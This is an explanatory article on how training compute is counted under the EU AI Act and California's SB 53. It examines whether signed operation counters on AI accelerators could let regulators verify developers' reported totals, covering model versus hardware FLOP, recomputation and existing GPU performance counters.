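# Counting operations on AI chips to verify how much compute a training run used

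## Compute thresholds and the proposal to count operations on the chip

Compute metering is a proposed way to check how much computation was used to train an AI model. The chips used for training would count the operations they perform and sign the counts, and a regulator would add up the counts and compare the total with a legal threshold. Several laws now identify the most powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, and the companies that train the models currently calculate that amount themselves.

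Computation, or "compute", is a rough stand-in for what a model can do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), it appeals to lawmakers because large-scale training needs physical sites that draw a great deal of power, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and operations can in principle be counted. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell under California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. Even a perfect count would therefore measure the size of a training run but not how dangerous the model is.

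### Operations, chips and training runs

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or one addition. Computers store floating-point numbers as a few significant digits with an exponent, much like scientific notation. An integer operation does the same kind of arithmetic on whole numbers. Work is measured in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, but many writers use "FLOPS" for both. The legal thresholds apply to work, so two training runs with the same total FLOP count the same, even if one ran slowly on a few chips and the other quickly on many.

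An accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as a data-centre GPU or Google's TPU. Its matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, do most of the arithmetic in training by multiplying small blocks of numbers and adding up the products. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 operations at that speed, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

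A model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, the chips pass text through the model as tokens (words or parts of words), measure how far the model's predictions were from the real text, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards, the developer usually trains the model further, by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Whether this later training counts towards a threshold depends on the law.

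### The thresholds in December 2026

The European Union has the lowest threshold now in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 51*). Such a model is classed as one "with systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties, which Ansari says include risk assessment, mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines cover what counts towards the cumulative total. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but it will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

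The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments wanted an update and that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to an update at that time.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The figure explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Some duties apply to every developer above the threshold, but the heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier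 developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Other states have copied this definition. New York's RAISE Act at first added its own minimum of $100 million in compute cost, but amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that keeps the figure of 10^26 and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). There is no federal threshold, though a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add a federal definition.

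In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above a set number of operations, and cloud companies to report such runs by foreign customers. The government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari says the order showed that compute reporting is practical to administer, but that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be from a developer with a reason to mislead.

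### Who supplies the number

In all of these regimes, the developer does the reporting. Under the EU's procedure, set out on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition for notification, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The provider must include the information needed to show this. Early notice is feasible because training takes considerable planning and providers allocate the compute in advance, according to Recital 112 on Mishcon de Reya's site.

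The Commission may designate a model that nobody told it about, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But these requests produce more documents from the same company. They can expose inconsistencies in the company's account, but they are much less useful if the account is consistent.

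California requires less disclosure. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives a website, a means of contact, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The report need not include a compute figure, so each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 operations and does not have to publish the calculation. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, with the aim of finding ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

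The Illinois audits may not help much here either. They check the compliance of developers that the act covers, and a company that calculates its own total as below 10^26 operations would presumably see no need to hire an auditor. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment had to rely on outside estimates to say which models had passed California's threshold. It found only a few, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Ansari compared the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme, and found that none had set up an independent technical means of verifying reported compute.

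The consequences of a wrong figure depend on which side of the threshold it falls. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 operations but calculated 0.9 × 10^25. In the EU the presumption would appear not to apply, and the developer would send no notification and take on none of the systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission designated the model on other grounds. If the error came to light, the developer could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The article covers negligence as well as intent, and includes incorrect or misleading information, so careless arithmetic could be enough. If a developer instead calculated a figure above the threshold when the true figure was below it, it would take on duties it did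 not owe.

Under California's SB 53, a developer whose total is understated falls outside the definition and does not have to publish a transparency report or report critical safety incidents. The penalty is less clear, because the law does not specifically mention wrong operation counts. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and forbids large developers to misstate their compliance with their own frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Liability would more likely arise from the developer's failure to publish the required documents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation that applies only to large developers. That maximum is one per cent of the compute spending that New York first proposed as its threshold.

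### The proposal

A signed count would give the regulator a figure that does not depend on the developer's accounts. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that at least one AI laboratory estimate the computing power behind a single project "in great detail" and report on whether others could adopt the method. This still relied on the laboratory's own bookkeeping. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, instead proposed mechanisms on the chip that could let developers credibly report training runs above a threshold.

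The hardware part relies on attestation. An attestation is a statement about a device, signed with a key held inside that device, that an outsider can check. The technique is already widely used for other purposes. Google, for example, uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, according to CNAS. Attestation appeals to developers because a chip can attest to a quantity of computation without revealing the code or the data. A meter would only report the count, so the proposal is also milder than "operating licences", which CNAS treats separately and under which a chip stops working unless someone renews its key.

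In its simplest form the scheme works like this. Each chip holds a counter that rises as the chip works. The chip signs one reading at the start of the training run and another at the end, each with the chip's identity attached. The regulator checks the signatures, subtracts the first reading from the last for every chip, and adds up the differences:

C = (e₁ − s₁) + (e₂ − s₂) + … + (eₙ − sₙ)

Here s is a chip's reading at the start, e is its reading at the end, n is the number of chips, and C is the total to compare with 10^25 or 10^26. Depending on the version of the scheme, the counter records operations, active cycles (ticks of the chip's clock during which a given unit is doing work), or utilisation (the share of the chip's capacity in use). If it records active cycles or utilisation, the regulator must convert the reading into operations.

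A counter records only operations already performed, but both the EU and California rules can apply before a model crosses the compute threshold. The EU's duty to notify can begin when a provider learns that its model will cross the threshold, and California's definition covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross it. The forecast would still come from the developer, though it could later be checked against the count.

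The hardware is not ready either. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could achieve adequate security with 18 months to four years of serious effort. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as requiring research and development, a grade for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The two assessments are compatible because CNAS estimated how much effort was needed and did not predict that companies would undertake it.

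### Five premises

C is the number the law refers to only if five conditions hold. A scheme that meets only four of them may give the wrong answer.

Compute thresholds are set in operations, so checking them requires a count of operations or of something that converts to operations by a known factor. Counting operations on the chip meets this requirement, but even an accurate count may include work that the rule excludes. EU law also names only floating-point operations, while California law includes integer operations as well, so on a literal reading the same run could have a different total under each law.

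The count needs to be accurate, because near a threshold an error of ten per cent can determine whether the law applies. A counter could be wrong if it only samples the chip's activity from time to time instead of recording every event, or if it assumes that an instruction did its full amount of arithmetic when part of the hardware was idle.

The count is authentic, meaning that the regulator receives the figure the chip recorded. This is hard to ensure because the chip sits in the inspected party's building. CNAS warns that commercial security features are typically not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and notes that the "adversary" may be an ordinary company trying to avoid a regulation.

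The laws set their thresholds per model, but a chip's counter rises with any work the chip does. The same machines may train one model in the morning, answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run a failed experiment overnight. California's total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the relevant work may be spread over several periods, months apart and on different clusters. Someone has to identify which periods belong to the same model, and if the developer does this, verification again relies partly on self-reporting.

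The proposal assumes that the count includes every chip, and signatures protect this assumption less than the others. If a developer leaves a fifth of its chips out of the sum, every signature on the remaining readings is still valid, and nothing in those readings shows the gap. Chips made before meters existed, or rented from a company in another country, can also be missing from the count without any intent to deceive.

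In a hypothetical training run, a developer trains a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. The model has 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and trains on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (15 trillion). The developer uses 16,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, for a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Real training runs below this peak because the chips' matrix units sometimes have to wait for data.

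## Which operations the rules count and which the chip executes

Training the hypothetical model requires 3.6 × 10^25 operations in theory, but the chips might execute 4.8 × 10^25 because they often repeat part of the work to save memory. Counters on the chips would record the larger total, whereas the European Commission lets developers report the smaller one.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Nvidia, defines both quantities. Model FLOP are the operations needed for one forward and one backward pass through the model, regardless of the software and hardware. Hardware FLOP are the operations the chips actually perform. Adding up all the passes gives the totals for a training run.

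### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are rectangular tables of parameters. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running total. These are two operations, so the forward pass of a model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token.

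The backward pass determines how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It runs from the last layer of the model to the first. At each layer the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which gives the adjustment to make, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the calculation for the layer before requires. Each of these is a matrix product as large as the one in the forward pass and costs another 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes 4P operations per token, and the two passes together take 6P. For D tokens of training text, the total is

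C ≈ 6 × P × D

For the hypothetical run, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Many papers write N for the number of parameters and call the formula the 6ND rule. Updating the parameters at the end of each batch adds almost nothing to the count, because a batch can contain millions of tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P is the number in use.

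The rule leaves out one sizeable item, the work of comparing each token with the other tokens in the same passage during the attention step. This work grows with the length of the passage. By Korthikanti and colleagues' formula, it adds a fraction s/6h to the total, where s is the length of the passage in tokens and h is the model's width, the number of numerical values that represent each token inside the model. Google's formula for its PaLM model, reproduced in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), contains the same term.

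A model with 124 layers and a width of 16,384 has about 400 billion parameters. If it trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, attention would add about 8%, bringing the total to 3.9 × 10^25 operations. With passages of 131,072 tokens, attention would add 133%, but developers have so far used such long passages for only a small part of training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) calculated 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the simple rule, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 they calculated with a more detailed one.

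### Recomputation

The forward pass produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass uses. By Korthikanti and colleagues' formula, storing all the activations for a single 2,048-token passage of text takes about 275 gigabytes for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. The chips in their experiments had 80 gigabytes each. Developers can spread the activations over many chips, but they can also discard most of them and recalculate them later.

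With full recomputation, the chip saves only the input to each layer during the forward pass. For the GPT-3 passage, these inputs take up less than 5 gigabytes. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chip runs that layer forward again from its saved input to recover the missing activations. It uses them to calculate the adjustments, then discards them and moves to the layer before. Every layer therefore runs forward twice, and the number of operations per parameter and token rises from 2 + 4 = 6 to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The hypothetical run executes 8 × P × D = 4.8 × 10^25 operations, a third more than without recomputation. The extra operations don't change the finished model, because the second forward pass only reproduces numbers that the chip had already calculated.

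Full recomputation made training 39% slower in the Nvidia team's test on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. The team proposed recomputing only the part of the attention step that takes up a lot of memory but needs little arithmetic, which added 7% to the time in the same test. By their figures, this adds 2.7% to the number of operations for GPT-3 and 1.6% for a 530-billion-parameter model. At 2.7%, the hypothetical run would execute about 3.7 × 10^25 operations instead of 4.8 × 10^25.

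NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a documentation page for its training software, recommends starting with this selective form and using full recomputation only if the model still does not fit in memory. Recomputation can also happen without the developer choosing it. *Min-cut optimal recomputation with AOTAutograd*, a post on a PyTorch developers' forum, describes a compiler that inserts recomputation automatically and often makes training run faster and use less memory. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data and have hardware totals that differ by up to a third, and one of them might not know exactly how much its software had recomputed.

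The gap could be wider still. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gave a hypothetical example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25 because of substantial recomputation. One full extra forward pass would raise the count to only 1.33 × 10^25. Reaching 1.5 × 10^25 would take one and a half extra forward passes, for a total of 9 operations per parameter and token. Scher and Thiergart were concerned that an operator could exploit the gap by attributing 0.5 × 10^25 operations to recomputation when they really came from an undeclared second job.

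### What the EU counts

The AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation "used for" training, which could mean either quantity. Hardware FLOP is perhaps the more natural reading, since recomputation also uses the chips. However, the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, lists "recomputation of activations to save memory" among the work that developers need not include.

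The phrase "need not" lets a developer leave out recomputation but does not clearly forbid including it. A developer with 8 × 10^24 model FLOP and full recomputation could report that figure and stay below the threshold, although its chips executed 1.07 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's reading is not final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

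The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* had the same exclusion. The Forum, an association of AI developers, argued that the added operations only recompute information that could have been stored, and do not make the model more capable. Its members benefit from a lower count, but the argument is sound if the threshold is meant to identify capable models. If these operations counted, a developer could avoid regulation by buying chips with more memory.

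For everything else, the Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes any work that directly changes the parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as the original training. A developer that merges several models into one also counts the compute used to train the weights it combined.

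The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text written by other AI models, counts if the data are not publicly accessible. This includes the compute for samples the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed them all to find the 10.

This can outweigh the training itself. Suppose that 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the hypothetical run are private synthetic text, that a model of the same size wrote them, and that the developer kept one sample in ten. The model generated 50 trillion tokens, each of which took only a forward pass:

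2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^25

The run's cumulative total is then 7.6 × 10^25 operations, less than half of which come from training on the text. If the synthetic text were publicly accessible, the 4 × 10^25 operations used to generate it would not count, because, according to the Commission, such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

The Commission also leaves out evaluations, safety tests, the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning, and the training of the parent models used in distillation. It excludes research that improves the model only through what its developers learned, such as exploratory projects and failed experiments with synthetic data. The annex does not cover training steps that a developer discards and repeats after a chip fails. These steps probably would not count under the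 general rule, but a chip counter would record them. The effect is probably small, because Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that failures every three hours reduced the efficiency of Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

Erben and colleagues, whose study does not represent the Commission's position, proposed a narrower test. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Synthetic text that could just as well train another model fails this test, so the 4 × 10^25 operations in the example above would not count. They acknowledged, however, that a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation as part of training. They also thought it would be difficult to audit a dataset for synthetic text and establish which model wrote it. This is a weakness of the Commission's rule, because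 a regulator who cannot identify the text cannot add up the operations that produced it.

Their test still counts much of the compute used to generate training data. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. The moves were useful only for training AlphaGo Zero as it was at that moment, so the search counts under this test.

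Reinforcement learning of language models now works in a similar way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection that uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The 6PD rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for this stage, a third of the EU threshold. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. At the hypothetical chip's peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, that many chips could execute up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations in four weeks. Generating text uses only a small part of a chip's peak, so the real figure could be much lower. But the count for the initial training run alone does not show whether the model's total exceeds 10^25.

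### The Commission's two methods and the permitted error

Developers may use any estimation method. In the architecture-based approach, they multiply the number of passes made during training by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, the Commission accepts 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In one of its examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

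The Commission's footnote on when a model is large enough for this formula appears to contain a mistake. It treats a model as large if it has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. But in Korthikanti and colleagues' formula, the input's length matters relative to the model's width, not its parameter count. The hypothetical model easily passes the Commission's test with passages of 131,072 tokens, even though attention would then more than double its total operation count.

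The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

The Commission estimates training compute as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s and U is the average utilisation. It applied this formula to an image model that took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, the result is about 10^23 FLOP.

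The annex does not specify which operations U should include, and the formula's result depends on that choice. If the hypothetical run lasts 65 days, the 16,000 chips could execute 9 × 10^25 operations at peak speed. With full recomputation they execute 4.8 × 10^25, so their utilisation is 53%. If U includes only the model FLOP, it is 40% and the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25. Since the Commission excludes recomputation, it presumably wants the lower figure, but a developer could not get that figure from measurements of how busy the chips were.

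Developers often publish the 40% figure, which is called model FLOP utilisation. They calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need, then dividing by the chips' peak operations per second. If they put this percentage into the hardware formula, the number of chips and the hours cancel out, and the result is 6 × P × D again. Little of the information in this calculation comes from the chip. For example, the GPU tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI computing systems, estimates the operations per token from a description of the model's architecture that accompanies the recording of a run.

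Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both estimates, so that a large discrepancy would alert the regulator to a possible error or undercount. This is a good idea if the utilisation comes from the chips' own logs, which they also wanted developers to keep, but it does not work with model FLOP utilisation, because the two estimates would then agree automatically. For 23 models with enough published data, they found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Full recomputation alone would produce a factor of 1.33, but several other inputs, such as utilisation, could also contribute to the difference.

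They would then compare the average of the two estimates with the threshold. For the hypothetical run, the geometric mean used in their main text is 4.16 × 10^25, and the harmonic mean used in their annex is 4.11 × 10^25. Both averages treat the estimates as imperfect measurements of the same quantity. If the estimates differ because of recomputation, each correctly measures a different quantity, and their average is neither the number of operations the model required nor the number the chips executed.

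The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate, in the developer's best judgement, and expects developers to document their assumptions. It explained that precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. The margin is generous, since a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within it.

Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, it also allows larger overestimates than underestimates. If the correct figure for the hypothetical run is 3.6 × 10^25 and the developer reports the chips' count of 4.8 × 10^25, the error is 25% of the reported figure, which is within the margin. If the two figures were swapped, the error would be 33%, which is outside it. A developer that submitted raw chip counts under the EU's rule would usually be accurate enough, though it might take on duties it did not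 owe.

### California's wording

SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Its definition does not mention recomputation, synthetic data or discarded experiments, and it gives no formula or margin of error.

| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data | Not mentioned |
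| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Need not count | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate reward model | Need not count | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Recomputation | Need not count | Depends on how the developer measures utilisation | Not mentioned |

A literal reading of the California definition favours hardware FLOP, because recomputed operations are floating-point operations that the developer uses to train the model. A developer could argue that the legislature meant the industry's usual measure, which excludes recomputed operations. The difference matters for any run that uses full recomputation and has between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 model FLOP. For instance, in a run with 8 × 10^25 model FLOP, the chips execute 1.07 × 10^26 operations, so the model is a frontier model only if recomputed operations count.

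The reference to integers causes less trouble than it might seem, since the Frontier Model Forum also recommended counting both floating-point and integer operations when developers use them to train a model. But chips also use integer arithmetic for routine tasks such as calculating memory addresses, and a counter that followed the California definition word for word would have to count that too, which the legislature probably did not intend.

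### A faster way to multiply matrices

Recomputation makes the hardware total larger than the model total, but a different method of multiplying matrices could make it smaller. The ordinary method multiplies two n × n matrices with about n³ multiplications and n³ additions, or 2n³ operations. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found that if each matrix is split into four blocks, seven block multiplications are enough instead of the usual eight. The method needs some extra additions, but for large matrices they add little, and the total falls by almost an eighth. Using the method again within each block multiplication cuts the remaining total by almost another eighth.

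Suppose a developer trains a model for which 6 × P × D gives 1.1 × 10^25, and uses Strassen's method once in every matrix product. The chips execute about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but the finished model is the same apart from rounding errors. This example is mainly a test of the definition, not a practical way to train, because matrix units are built for the ordinary method, and Strassen's moves more data and tends to lose some numerical accuracy. Still, the chips' total is not always an upper limit on model FLOP, although Erben and colleagues described hardware-based estimates as a natural ceiling.

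The test also shows that the definition of model FLOP relies on a convention. If these are the operations that training "requires", and a faster method produces the same result with fewer operations, then training required fewer than the formula gives. Nobody knows the smallest number that would be enough. In practice, the 6 reflects the number of operations the ordinary method uses, and model FLOP are a nominal count, which a formula assigns to a task regardless of how a particular machine performs it.

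Supercomputing has relied on nominal counts for decades. The LINPACK benchmark, the basis of the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers, measures how quickly a machine solves a large system of n linear equations. Users calculate the number of operations from a formula, instead of counting them, and divide it by the time the machine took. According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, the algorithm must use 2/3 n³ operations plus a smaller term that grows with n², which excludes Strassen's method. An older version with 1,000 equations, which requires about 6.7 × 10^8 operations, had looser rules. According to Netlib's *LINPACK Benchmark Ax=b*, users could run any optimised program but were to count the operations as if it had used standard Gaussian elimination, the textbook method.

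Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *AIPerf*, applied the idea to AI to rank computers by how fast they train neural networks. They found that Nvidia's profiling tools could record the operations executed, but the tools worked only on Nvidia's chips and had to replay each piece of the program, which was extremely slow. They therefore calculated the number of operations from the network and its data, without allowing for any optimisation, so a computer that used a shortcut was still credited with the full amount of work.

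A nominal count suits a legal threshold for the same reason. The threshold stands in for the model's capabilities, which neither Strassen's method nor recomputation changes, so it makes sense for the model's count to stay the same too. The main objection is that if methods change a lot, a nominal count ends up far from the number of operations the chip performs. Erben and colleagues recommended calculating the number of operations actually performed for models that replace most multiplications with much less demanding operations.

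The LINPACK precedent also has a limit. Everyone who submits a LINPACK result solves the same kind of problem, and the solution is easy to check. But the nominal count for a training run depends on P and D, which the developer supplies. A regulator with access to the finished model could count its parameters, but the number of training tokens is much harder to establish afterwards.

### What a counter could supply

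If the rule means operations executed, as California's wording suggests, a counter on the chip measures the right quantity. The regulator could compare the hypothetical run's total of 4.8 × 10^25 with the threshold without knowing anything about the model's architecture. Scher and Thiergart noted that utilisation is easier to measure when it is based on hardware FLOP, because basing it on model FLOP requires the number of tokens processed.

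Under the Commission's interpretation, the counter gives an upper limit on model FLOP, as long as the developer uses ordinary matrix multiplication. If all the relevant chips together executed fewer than 10^25 operations, the model FLOP are also below the threshold. A count between 10^25 and 1.33 × 10^25 is inconclusive, because full recomputation could account for the excess. Above that, the developer would have to point to other repetition or waste to show it was below the threshold. The relevant chips include any that generated private synthetic data, and deciding which chips' work belongs to a run is a separate problem.

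The chip cannot correct for recomputation. When it runs a layer forward a second time, it executes the same instructions on the same numbers, and a simple counter rises by the same amount. The information about what the chip repeated is in the training software, which the developer controls.

If the rule means a nominal count, the counter can only check the developer's declaration. The developer would state the parameters, the tokens and the amount of recomputation, and the regulator would calculate what the chips should have recorded. If the developer of the hypothetical model declared full recomputation but only half the real number of tokens, the regulator would calculate 2.4 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would have to explain why the chips recorded 4.8 × 10^25.

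But a more careful developer could make a false claim that matches the chips' readings. Training on 20 trillion tokens without recomputation also takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations, so the developer could do that and claim to have used 15 trillion tokens with full recomputation. In the same way, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 model FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, could be reported as one of 0.9 × 10^25, which is below it. Every reading from the chips would be genuine, so the regulator would need to inspect the training code or re-run part of the training to tell the two apart.

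## How accelerators count operations today

Accelerators already contain performance counters, which are registers that count events on the chip. Some of them count matrix operations quite directly. But chipmakers designed the counters, and the software that reads them, mainly to help programmers find out why their code is slow, whereas a regulator would need a total for every chip over a run that may last months.

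### From an event to a number

A chip does its arithmetic in execution units, each of which handles certain kinds of instruction. The unit sends a signal whenever a chosen event happens, such as the execution of a matrix instruction, and each signal raises the value in a register. Software reads the register through the driver that controls the chip, once at the start of a period and once at the end, and subtracts the first value from the second.

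An accelerator has many copies of each unit. Nvidia's A100, for example, has 108 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its matrix units. According to the *Profiling Guide* for Nvidia's Nsight Compute tool, the software can give a counter's sum, average, minimum or maximum across all the copies. A regulator would need the sum, which on an A100 is 108 times the average.

The simplest thing to count is instructions. A single matrix instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers, called tiles, and adds the product to a third. In *Tensor Core Flops*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user wanted to count the operations in a program that used an instruction called HMMA.16816. The digits describe the tiles: the instruction multiplies a 16 × 16 block by a 16 × 8 block. The result has 16 × 8 entries, and each entry takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions:

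FLOP per instruction = 16 × 8 × 16 × 2 = 4,096

The number of operations is the number of instructions multiplied by 4,096. If the hypothetical run used only this instruction, its 4.8 × 10^25 hardware FLOP would take 1.2 × 10^22 instructions, or about 7.3 × 10^17 on each of the 16,000 chips.

The conversion is correct only if the software uses the right tile size for each type of instruction and the right definition of one instruction. NVIDIA lists some counts per warp, a group of 32 threads that run together, and others per thread. A warp executes the HMMA instruction jointly, so multiplying the per-thread count by 4,096 would overstate the total by a factor of 32.

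A counter of operations avoids this step. A reply in the *Tensor Core Flops* thread lists 20 such counters for the chip in the user's RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020, with separate entries for different number formats. The user had not seen them because they were added in a later version of Nsight Compute. However, the tool uses "counter" for both raw values from the chip and values that software calculates, so some of these operation counts may be instruction counts that the tool has already multiplied. If a chip signed only the raw value, the signature would not cover the multiplication.

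The size of the unit also affects how long a register can count before it restarts from zero. Each chip in the hypothetical run executes about 5.3 × 10^14 operations per second. A 64-bit register holds values up to about 1.8 × 10^19, so if it counted every operation on the chip individually, it would fill up and restart in less than ten hours. Software that missed the restart would undercount by 1.8 × 10^19 operations. If the register instead rose by one for every 512 operations, it would take about 200 days to fill, which is longer than the run.

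With sampling, the hardware checks what the chip is doing at regular intervals instead of recording every event. In one of Nsight Compute's sampling methods, perhaps every 2,048 clock cycles on large chips, a sampler in each multiprocessor picks an active warp and records which instruction that warp has reached. Random error is a minor problem. If a program is running its matrix code in 60% of 10,000 independent samples, the standard error is half a percentage point, and a chip collects that many samples in a fraction of a second. But converting this share of samples to a number of operations requires further assumptions about how much work the chip did between samples.

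### What the makers document

Nsight Compute gives the most detail, but it changes how the program runs. The chip can collect only a limited number of hardware counters at once, so if a user asks for more, the tool runs each kernel (a single program that the chip executes) several times and collects different counters each time. It saves the memory that the kernel changes and restores it before every repeat. By default it also runs kernels one at a time, empties the chip's caches and limits the clock speed. The tool can instead repeat the whole application, but each extra pass of the hypothetical run would take another 65 days.

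A developer would not need to profile the whole run to count its operations, because training repeats nearly the same step over and over. If the hypothetical run used batches of 15 million tokens, it would have a million steps, and a profiler would find about 4.8 × 10^19 operations in each. Multiplying the count for one step by a million would give an accurate total if the other steps were the same, but the regulator would have to take the developer's word for that and for the number of steps.

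NVIDIA warns that the operations per second calculated with its profilers differ from the figure used in export controls. It says nobody should rely on the profilers' figure to check a chip against the export limits.

Nvidia offers a program called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) for monitoring whole data centres. According to Nvidia's documentation page *Profiling*, DCGM reads the hardware counters continuously with little effect on performance, once a second by default and at most ten times a second. It measures matrix work as the fraction of clock cycles in which the matrix units were active. In one example on an A100, a test program calculated its own rate as about 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second, while DCGM displayed 93% activity but no operation count.

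Nvidia's chips since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, have another interface for these readings. It uses counters that accumulate continuously, so it does not miss short bursts of work, according to *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, a presentation from RWTH Aachen University (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026). But software cannot retrieve the raw values, only percentages for the time between two readings taken at least a tenth of a second apart. The chip therefore seems to keep the kind of running totals a meter would need, but the documented interface does not provide them.

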